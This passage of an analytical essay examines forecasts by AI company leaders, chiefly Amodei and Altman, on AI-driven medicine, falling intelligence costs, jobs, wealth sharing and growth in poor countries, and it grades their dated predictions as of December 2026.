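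For mental health, Amodei expects four lines of research to work together: new drugs and genetics, devices that measure and alter the activity of individual neurons, computational theories of the brain, and behavioural treatments, including an AI coach. Studying artificial neural networks might help, because scientists can experiment on them without cutting into an animal's brain. He thinks conditions tied to brain structure, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, will be harder to treat. Ordinary problems such as anger and poor concentration should become easier to manage, and experiences of awe or joy more common. Amodei used to build neural probes and says he is no expert in psychiatric disease. Unlike his cancer forecast, which is based on a measured trend, this one rests only on his reasoning that scientists without AI would probably cure or prevent most mental illness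 in a hundred years, so AI could do it in ten.

### When waiting sets the pace

Suppose that a share *s* of a project's time is waiting that nothing can shorten, and that AI does all the other work *k* times as fast. The project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, the result stays below 1/*s*. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For a project that now takes ten years, it gives:

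| Share of time that is fixed waiting | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest takes no time | Shortest possible duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 6 years |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3 years |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times | 1 year |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times | 6 months |

A tenfold gain therefore requires fixed waiting to take up no more than 10% of the project. In drug development today, it takes up far more. Discovery is typically the first four years of a decade or more, according to Abbas Kazimi's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026). Kazimi runs Nimbus Therapeutics, which uses AI to discover drugs, so he has no reason to play down AI's value. If the remaining six years of a ten-year project can't shrink, instant discovery would make the project only 1.7 times as fast. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives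 a median of 8.3 years for the clinical phase and 10 to 15 years for the whole process, which puts the limit between 1.2 and 1.8 times.

Amodei's assumption of about one year per drug would change the limit to tenfold, because one year is 10% of the project's present ten. But reaching that limit would require discovery to take no time. If discovery took 40% of its present four years, the project would last 2.6 years and the gain would be less than fourfold.

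*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same law to defend Amodei's estimate. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a sequence of new insights that have to come one after another, research can speed up at most tenfold, which matches his forecast. The match gives the forecast limited support, because the 10% is an assumption and the law gives a maximum, not a likely result. The paper also assumes that more AI agents can't speed up insight, whereas Amodei's case depends on AI supplying more of it.

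### What parallel work and better experiments can repair

Amodei has two answers to this arithmetic: AI can run many projects at once, and it can choose its experiments better. Running projects in parallel produces more results but doesn't make any single result arrive sooner. Suppose an industry produces ten new drugs a year, and AI lets it start ten times as many projects, each with instant discovery and six years of trials. For the first six years, the industry still produces ten drugs a year, from projects already under way, and after that it produces a hundred a year. The ten-year total is 460 drugs, 4.6 times the 100 it would have produced without AI.

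Parallel work also can't help when one project needs the result of another. Three six-year steps that must be done in sequence take eighteen years, however many laboratories there are. Amodei accepts that some discoveries form such chains, but thinks that many and perhaps most do not. The extra trials would also need funding and patients. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* quotes Ben Liu, head of the drug developer Formation Bio, on what a pharmaceutical company told him when he offered it a promising drug: "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute."

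Choosing better experiments helps more, because part of today's delay comes from failures. According to figures in *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, only about 7.9% of drugs that enter trials are approved. If AI raised that to 50%, the same number of trials would produce about six times as many medicines, and researchers would less often have to start again after years of work. Each successful drug would still spend as long in trials as it does now.

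*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) responds to an interview in which Amodei suggested that trials might soon take a year. Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who co-founded a project on clinical trial reform, separates the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes. Her best example is osteoporosis. A rat model predicts drugs' effects on human bones so well that 83.7% of the large final-stage trials succeed, against about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

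This is strong evidence that reliable drugs don't guarantee fast trials. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's 2024 claim, which was about drugs with much larger effects. A pill that prevented nearly every fracture would show its benefit after fewer fractures in the comparison group, and so in a smaller or shorter trial. But trials of drugs for ageing, or for preventing diseases that take decades to appear, would still be slow, because researchers have to wait to see who falls ill however good the drug is. Amodei and Teslo both hope for biological markers that reveal the effect early, but Teslo notes that getting bone density accepted as such a marker took twelve years, mostly because of scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process.

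### Which delays could shrink

Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how much of the waiting is unavoidable. McCarty, an editor at the biology publisher Asimov Press, thinks many of the delays come from the lab work itself. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in nearly all molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to try it. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined an experiment. To catch the problem, a robot would have needed to detect an oily film that nobody had told it to look for.

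McCarty agrees with Amodei about which factors slow biology down. Their main disagreement is over whether better AI or faster experiments must come first. Amodei expects AI to speed up experiments, but McCarty argues that much of the AI progress this requires depends on faster experiments, because AI can't model a cell well until scientists have better measurements of cells. McCarty's examples also show that some biological delays can be shortened. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes, but laboratories could switch to a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia that divides every 9.4 minutes.

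Regulatory delays could shrink too. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi propose that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tie each requirement to a specific uncertainty. A near copy of an approved biological drug may not need a new trial to show that it works, because laboratory tests can show that it matches the original. A drug for Alzheimer's disease that acts on an untested target does need one, even if an algorithm predicts with high confidence that it will work. Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which sponsors of most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her that they can start dosing patients there about twice as fast as in the United States. These reforms would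 make AI more useful in medicine, but legislators and regulators would have to adopt them, however capable the models become.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that output per researcher usually declines as a field matures, but suggests this may be only "a minor friction" once millions of AI researchers are at work. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a related argument by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that slow innovation in one sector holds back every sector that depends on it. Trials could be the slow sector in medicine. Acemoglu limited his forecast of AI's economic effects to ten years and was sceptical of longer-range predictions about research productivity.

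*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the most thorough case on Amodei's side. They think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, even after allowing for slow experiments and the need for physical equipment. In their simple model, a thousandfold increase in research effort increases the pace of progress somewhat more than tenfold. If returns fall steadily, each tenfold increase in effort little more than doubles the pace. Amodei's definition includes the equivalent of 10 to 100 million workers, which is 20 to 200 times the 500,000 or so life scientists whom McCarty counts in the United States. At that rate of return, biology would speed up roughly three to six times. Geniuses should count for more than average researchers, so the true figure could be higher, but diminishing returns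 could still cancel most of the advantage of having millions of copies.

### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

Amodei's forecast is about powerful AI, which doesn't exist yet, so the record of today's AI can't refute it. So far, today's AI has sped up the early parts of the process first. Kazimi reports that in one programme his chemists built a model in nine days to solve a safety-related design problem, and that coding agents rewrote a large program in about a week, a job that might once have taken months.

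Rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs, is a more complete example. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company's scientists report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that they went from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months, then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers. In the next trial, described in *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. This is encouraging, but groups of about 18 people are too small to prove much.

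The final-stage trial began in September 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists about 320 patients, each treated for a year, at 47 centres, with main results due in October 2029. Each patient's treatment takes only about a third of the 37 months between the trial's start and its main results. Much of the rest is presumably recruitment, which AI might shorten by matching patients to trials more quickly.

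The usual figures for AI-designed drugs as a group come from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group. By the end of 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase 1, which tests safety in a small number of people, and 21 had succeeded. *Redefining drug discovery* compares this rate of nearly 90% with a historical 40 to 65%. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, success fell to about 40%. ProMarket calls this the industry's ordinary rate, but it would be an improvement on the 29% average cited in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. BioSpace also notes that AI-focused companies had completed only ten such trials. Four successes in ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%, so the data can't show whether AI-designed drugs do better than average in Phase 2.

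Even on the favourable reading, the gain is modest. A drug with an 88% chance of passing Phase 1 and a 40% chance of passing Phase 2 has a 35% chance of passing both. With historical rates of 53% for Phase 1, the middle of the range, and 29% for Phase 2, the chance is 15%. AI would then have slightly more than doubled the share of drugs that pass both phases. Part of that gain may come from choosing safer projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Such drugs would do well in Phase 1 whether or not AI had helped design them.

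AI drug discovery has also had failures. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, and BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug.

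Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that clinical trial timelines grew by more than a third over the past decade and that more than half of trial sites are short of capacity. OpenAI puts the average trial timeline at nearly seven and a half years. Formation Bio and other companies now use AI to speed up trials (Perrigo, 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*), but the industry-wide figures don't yet show a benefit.

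The drug closest to approval is a good test of Amodei's claim that trials go quickly when a treatment works very well. Nimbus discovered zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, using physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, though Nimbus's head of research declines to call it an AI drug. The Japanese company Takeda then tested it in final-stage trials with nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). In the two main trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. It also beat an existing drug of the same type in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. Few drugs have so large an effect, and few diseases show it so quickly. Yet Nimbus identified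 the compound in 2020, and the FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, even with a priority review, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). That is more than six years, compared with the one year Amodei forecasts. Some of that time presumably went on establishing that the pill is safe for people who may take it for years, and a large effect on the skin doesn't shorten that work.

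## How cheap intelligence would become prosperity for everyone

Beyond better medicine, the company leaders expect much of the prosperity they promise to come from falling prices. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman calls intelligence and energy "the fundamental limiters on human progress" and writes that with plenty of both, people could in theory have anything else. He adds "and good governance" only in brackets, though it may be the hardest condition to meet.

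### Machines that build machines

Altman thinks several self-reinforcing loops will make intelligence cheap. AI earns money, which pays for more datacenters, which run more AI. As machines take over building datacenters, the cost of intelligence should fall close to the cost of electricity. Even if people have to make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", he writes, those robots could then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and datacenters.

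The speed of this loop depends on how long the robots take to double their number. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, or ten years at one year per doubling and thirty at three. Altman doesn't give a doubling time, and a realistic estimate would have to include the time needed to open mines, get permits and connect power stations as well as assemble robots. If people still have to do 5% of the labour, the same workforce can make at most twenty times as many robots as before, and then the supply of workers limits growth again.

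For datacenters, Altman does give a target. *Abundant Intelligence* proposes a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, though he says it will take years to reach that rate. At that rate, having to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student, as he describes, would delay one of them by only ten weeks, the time needed to build another ten gigawatts. But the datacenters built in a year, running constantly, would use about 455 terawatt-hours of electricity annually, more than a tenth of current US use. So building enough datacenters to make intelligence cheap would make energy scarcer, at least at first.

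Altman's essays give less detail on how energy becomes abundant. He was more specific in a 2022 post recruiting staff for Helion, a fusion company he has backed. Helion aimed to sell electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and to be able to build enough power plants within ten years to meet the world's current demand. He thought it was on course to demonstrate a net energy gain in 2024, but it did not. In the meantime, AI companies are looking for ways to manage the energy shortage. OpenAI has called for faster development of the electrical grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI companies should absorb any rise in electricity prices that their datacenters cause.

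### How fast the price of intelligence falls

The best-known number in Altman's economic argument is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compares this with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. Over ten years, that doubling would produce a hundredfold improvement, while a tenfold annual fall in price would produce a ten-billionfold one.

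His evidence is that the price per token, the word fragment AI companies use as a billing unit, dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's published prices do not support this figure.

| Model and date of price | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6 times and 4 times |
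| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200 times and 100 times |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | 12 times and 6 times |

Altman presumably meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model than GPT-4o, because only its price fits a 150-fold fall. The choice is reasonable, because a claim about the price of a given level of AI should compare models of similar ability. GPT-4o mini scored 82% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 86.4% for the original GPT-4. But a 150-fold fall in 16 months is about 43-fold a year, while the GPT-4o prices give a fall of only three- to sixfold a year. Altman's figure of tenfold a year lies between the two, and his example doesn't establish it.

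The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. A tenfold yearly drop was therefore a cautious summary of the record up to then. But it is a poor guide to total spending. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and, as Altman says, lower prices lead to much more use. Spending would double, for example, if the price fell tenfold while use rose twentyfold.

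The price also can't keep falling at this rate once it nears the cost of electricity. Altman says the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about three thousandths of a cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A 500-token answer at GPT-4o's August 2024 price costs half a cent, roughly 150 times as much. A tenfold annual fall would close that gap in a little over two years. After that, the price could fall only as fast as engineers reduced the energy needed for each answer or electricity became cheaper.

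### What happens to work

Low prices help people only if they still have an income. Altman, Zuckerberg and Amodei all look to the history of farming for reassurance or warning. Altman writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have "fake jobs", and he hopes we would think the same of jobs in the distant future. He predicts that whole classes of jobs will go away, but that people will find new things to do for one another. Zuckerberg writes in *Personal Superintelligence* that 90% of people were farmers 200 years ago, and that technology has since freed much of humanity to spend more time on what they choose.

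In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei starts from nearly the same statistic but bets "pretty strongly" that the pattern won't repeat. In his account, machines first made farmers more productive. When a machine does 90% of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and wages rise. Once machines did almost everything, the job disappeared, and people moved to factories and later to offices. This worked because people could always do something else better than machines could.

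Amodei thinks workers displaced by AI may no longer be able to move into other work. AI is improving faster than they can retrain. It also covers a wide range of mental work, so a graduate who can't find a job in finance may not find one in consulting or law either. It tends to overtake less able workers first, and ability is harder to change than occupation. Developers also look for what a model can't do and train the next one to do it, often within months, so the 10% of work left to people may not last.

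In 2025 he warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He repeats the warning in the 2026 essay, first writing that AI could "displace" these jobs and later that they would be "disrupted". The words describe different outcomes, because an employer can change a job completely and still need someone to do it.

Amodei was more hopeful in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he agreed that comparative advantage would keep people employed in the short term, and perhaps a little beyond the arrival of powerful AI. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can draft 1,000 contracts or 100 lesson plans, while a person can draft one of either. For each lesson plan drafted, the AI gives up ten contracts, while the person gives up only one. Both gain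 if the person writes lesson plans, the AI writes contracts, and they trade.

The principle guarantees the person something useful to do, but not a living wage. An hour of the person's work saves the AI a hundredth of an hour. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1, nobody will pay the person more than one cent for the lesson plan, and if explaining the task and checking the result costs more than that, nobody will hire the person. This is what Amodei has in mind in 2026 when he argues that the logic breaks down once AI is thousands of times more productive than people.

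The wage in this example depends on the price of AI. If computing power is so scarce that an hour of AI costs $2,000, the person can earn up to $20. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only while intelligence stays expensive. Altman expects it to become "too cheap to meter", so anyone who believes his forecast needs another reason to expect well-paid work.

Altman argues that we are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. Amodei is less sure. He says many people already find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist, and that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found that Anthropic's Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers. One family's experience of his own product is weak evidence. But he is right that the number of jobs in which people prefer a human matters most, since those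 jobs would have to employ nearly everyone. He also doubts that physical work will stay safe from automation for long, because AI can speed up the development of robots and then control them.

In June 2026 he described the danger a little more cautiously, as "a decent possibility" that AI causes large and lasting job losses despite everyone's efforts. He also expects new opportunities, including billion-dollar companies that one person could create.

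### Sharing the tool or sharing the money

The authors' plans for distribution follow from what they expect to happen to work.

| Author | Paid work | How people would share in the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Whole classes of jobs go, and people invent new ones | Very cheap AI, perhaps a "compute budget" for everyone, and shares in AI companies |
| Zuckerberg | People use AI to pursue their own goals | A personal superintelligence for everyone |
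| Amodei | Many entry-level jobs go within years, and eventually AI can do everything | Help for workers at first, then taxes and perhaps a basic income |

In *Three Observations*, Altman was open to giving everyone on earth a budget of computing power, though he also saw ways that "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" would do the same. Basic access would be cheap to provide. Ten gigawatts shared among eight billion people is 1.25 watts each, enough for about 88 average ChatGPT queries a day.

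Altman's larger promise, to give anyone in 2035 the combined intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025, is much harder to keep. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains would need 160 gigawatts to match eight billion of them. That is sixteen times the power Altman thought might let AI cure cancer, and it would serve only one person. Serving everyone at once would take more than 7,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the earth. The promise is therefore only a figure of speech unless computers become vastly more efficient than brains.

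Low prices also give people equal access to older AI but not to the newest. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, someone who can pay a tenth as much as the richest customers is one year behind them. If Altman is right that the value of extra intelligence accelerates, each year's improvement is worth more than the last, so being a year behind becomes a bigger disadvantage. His claim about value is therefore a reason to doubt his hope that low prices will be enough to spread the benefits.

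Zuckerberg also wants to give people the AI itself, so that they don't have to live on a dole. A personal AI would be useful for things people do for themselves, such as learning a language or understanding a diagnosis, but it is less promising as a source of income. If everyone has the same superintelligence, nobody can charge much for work that it can do. The money will then go to people who own things it can't copy, such as land or datacenters, and many of Zuckerberg's users might still need a dole.

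Amodei wants to share the wealth AI creates, and would start with measures that buy time. Governments could collect better data on job losses, give tax breaks to employers who keep their staff, and offer wage insurance, which compensates people who must take a lower-paid job. If the demand for labour falls permanently, he would move to a basic income or publicly funded investment accounts, paid for by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version of such a tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Anthropic put an initial $200 million into research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*.

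A tax on AI companies alone would not pay for a basic income of $1,000 a month for each of roughly 260 million American adults. That would cost $3.1 trillion a year, more than the entire $3 trillion in annual revenue that Amodei imagines for AI companies, chip makers and related businesses. Congress could raise the money with a broader tax if he is right about growth. The American economy, now worth about $30 trillion a year, would double in five years if it grew by 15% annually, and the same basic income would then cost about 5% of it.

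According to The Decoder, OpenAI's April 2026 paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" proposes a public wealth fund that pays citizens a share of the proceeds from AI, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also lists safety nets that would start automatically among the proposals. The company also wants governments to treat access to AI as a basic condition of economic life, like literacy or electricity.

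OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) is closer to Amodei's approach than Altman's blog posts are, because it proposes money for people as well as cheap access to AI. But OpenAI commits itself to little. On its page introducing the paper, the company describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* found the ideas more visionary and comprehensive than anything government had produced, while some critics quoted by Fortune (2026) saw them as cover for "regulatory nihilism".

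OpenAI later made a more definite offer, proposing to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to start such a fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% too. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both been open to partial public ownership, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

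Even if the AI industry became very successful, this dividend would be small. Amodei imagines AI and related companies reaching a value of $30 trillion. A 5% stake in all of them would be worth $1.5 trillion, or about $5,800 for each American adult. At a 4% return, each adult would receive about $230 a year. Altman's 2021 plan promised much more, around $13,500 a year, because it would have taxed all large companies and private land every year, whereas the new proposal takes a one-time 5% stake in a single industry.

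### Growth of 20% a year in poor countries

An American wealth fund would pay nothing to people in Nigeria or Bangladesh. Of these essays, Amodei's gives the most attention to poor countries. He is less confident about them than about medicine, because economies are complex and corruption and weak institutions get in the way. He is most hopeful about health, and guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Some of these benefits would need little local organisation. A single-dose malaria vaccine is much easier to deliver than repeated treatment, and scientists might release mosquitoes that can't carry the disease.

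He describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual economic growth in the developing world. Half would come from better economic decisions, perhaps with AI advising finance ministries and central banks, and half from the natural spread of new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level in five to ten years. The time needed depends on whether the 20% refers to total output or output per person, because the region's population is growing by about 2.5% a year.

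| Growth in total output | Population growth | Output per head after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% | 2.5% | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| 10% | None | $3,200 | $5,200 |
| 10% | 2.5% | $2,800 | $4,100 |

China's output per head is about $13,000. Even with a constant population, the region would fall just short of that after ten years, and with 2.5% population growth it would take about twelve. Getting there in five years would require growth of about 45% a year. Amodei also says much of the rest of the developing world would exceed current US output per head, which he puts at $75,000. But ten years of 20% growth multiplies output by 6.2, so a country would have to start at about $12,100 a head to reach that level. India, with less than $3,000, would end up below $19,000. These would still be very large gains, and Amodei describes the scenario as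 a goal, "not what happens by default".

Amodei's 20% growth rate is harder to defend than the arithmetic. He cites the East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century, which he credits to good policy, and adds another 10% for the spread of technology. But those countries grew so fast largely because their policies helped them adopt technology from abroad, so he is partly counting the same source of growth twice. They also relied on exporting goods made in factories with cheap labour. If the robots Altman predicts can run factories for little more than the cost of power, poor countries can no longer attract those factories with low wages. Amodei acknowledges that automation could be a problem for countries that haven't yet industrialised, but leaves it to economists and policymakers.

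In January 2026 he wrote that his earlier essay had suggested sustained growth of 10–20% a year "may be possible", without limiting this to poor countries. In the 2024 essay, he had described 10% as what East Asia had achieved and 20% as a dream for the developing world. The difference matters for equality. By his figures, Americans now produce 37.5 times as much per head as people in sub-Saharan Africa. If output per head grew by 20% a year in Africa and 10% in America, that ratio would fall to about 16 in ten years. If both grew by 20%, the ratio would stay at 37.5 and the gap in dollars would grow more than sixfold.

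### What stays scarce

AI can't make more land in London. In *Three Observations*, Altman expects many goods to become much cheaper but land and luxury goods to rise in price, perhaps "even more dramatically". Suppose a household spends 15% of its income on land, mainly through its rent or mortgage, and everything else becomes 90% cheaper. If its income stays the same, it is better off unless the price of land rises more than about sixfold. If its income halves, a threefold rise is enough to make it worse off. Tenants who lose their jobs could thus become poorer even as most prices fall, while landowners gain. In 2021 Altman also warned about land prices and proposed a land tax that would have returned some of that gain to the public, but he didn't repeat the proposal in 2025.

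Status is scarce because not everyone can rank above average. Amodei comes closest to addressing this when he discusses meaning. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind, and that he enjoys cycling up a mountain although others do it faster. He expects future societies to offer a far wider range of difficult projects. That would help by giving more people a contest they could win, but it would do less for someone whose standing in the community came from earning a good wage.

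Political power may be the most serious case. Amodei argues that democracy depends on governments needing the population to run the economy, and worries that people would lose this leverage along with their jobs. A basic income would not restore that leverage, because whoever pays the income can threaten to stop. Altman wants superintelligence "not too concentrated" in the hands of any person, company or country, and Zuckerberg relies on people to keep one another in check. Both approaches require people to control their AI as well as use it, which is doubtful if a few companies own the computers it runs on.

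### Whether institutions set the pace

Some critics accept that AI will be powerful but doubt that its power determines how fast society changes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet count as "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects. They place many AI chief executives among the "technological determinists", who believe superintelligence will overcome these obstacles, and cite Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example.

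The label only partly fits Amodei. In 2024 he included human constraints among the limits on the returns to intelligence, and in June 2026 he warned that a surge of new drugs could overwhelm regulators, who typically take seven to eight years over each one. He suggested that they prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and to use AI to choose doses and reduce the number of patients in trials. Kapoor and colleagues also use drug testing as an example, and ask what it would take to test drugs by computer.

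Amodei admits that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but says this will "merely buy us time". He expects start-ups to help slow companies adopt it, or to replace them. That is plausible in software or marketing, where a new company can open quickly and take its rivals' customers. It is much less plausible for a hospital, a power grid or a ministry of finance, which a start-up cannot simply replace. Altman also expects a gradual transition. He says the world "will not change all at once" and that OpenAI releases products early to give society time to adapt.

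If Amodei is right about start-ups and Kapoor and colleagues are right about public institutions, people could lose their wages in the first few years and wait a decade or more for cheaper housing, energy and medicine. Employers can stop hiring junior analysts without permission, but a new drug needs a regulator's approval, a new house needs planning permission and a new power station needs a grid connection.

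## How the dated predictions stand in December 2026

This section grades only predictions that have a date, a definition and a threshold that an outsider can observe. Grading needs to start from a rule because it is easy to judge a prediction too generously or too harshly after the event.

Much of what the company leaders wrote fails this rule. Altman's statement that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s has a date but no price or quantity that would count as abundant, so no outcome could prove him wrong. Hedging is a different problem, because an author who writes that something "may" happen gets some credit if it does but loses none if it doesn't. Several predictions say only that some kind of system will arrive. The natural threshold for those is one clear public example, though this is lenient.

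| Prediction | Due | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2022: the fusion company Helion is on course to show a net energy gain | 2024 | Missed | Helion did not show one |
| Altman, September 2024: superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | 2030 or later | Too vague | No definition of superintelligence |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Too vague | No measure of the change |
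| Altman, June 2025: systems that find novel insights will likely arrive | End of 2026 | Met | AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Altman, June 2025: robots that do real-world tasks may arrive | End of 2027 | Not yet due | A factory trial has gone well |
| Amodei, October 2024: AI cures or prevents most diseases, on an aggressive timeline | 2031 to 2036 | Not yet due | Depends on powerful AI |
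| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed | About half of Anthropic's code by then |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Too vague | Doesn't say whose code |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 | Not yet due | Small effects so far |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI may do most software engineering in six to twelve months | January 2027 | Not yet due | One month left |
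| Amodei, January 2026: powerful AI could be one to two years away | January 2028 | Not yet due | Some of the six properties are missing |

### Agents, insights and robots

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* has entries for 2025, 2026 and 2027, but the first is hardly a forecast. He posted the essay in June 2025 and wrote that the year "has seen the arrival" of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) doing "real cognitive work". He had made his forecast for 2025 that January in *Reflections*, where he wrote that agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies".

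Agents did arrive in 2025, but they could do little paid work unaided. The Remote Labor Index measures this by giving agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%.

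Some of that sixfold rise came from better equipment. The Decoder reports that the agents had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would before the first agent revised it. Altman was right about the direction, but a company that relied on agents for whole projects in 2025 would have had to repair or redo nearly every project.

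Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems able to "figure out novel insights." He hedged this prediction less than the one for 2027, and it came true.

The clearest case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false switches so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2^*n* steps. Faster methods existed, but many computer scientists assumed that the number of steps would always grow exponentially with *n*, and they used this assumption to argue that other problems are hard too. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic then posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026),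 and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), so the machines had almost certainly found an idea that people can understand and use.

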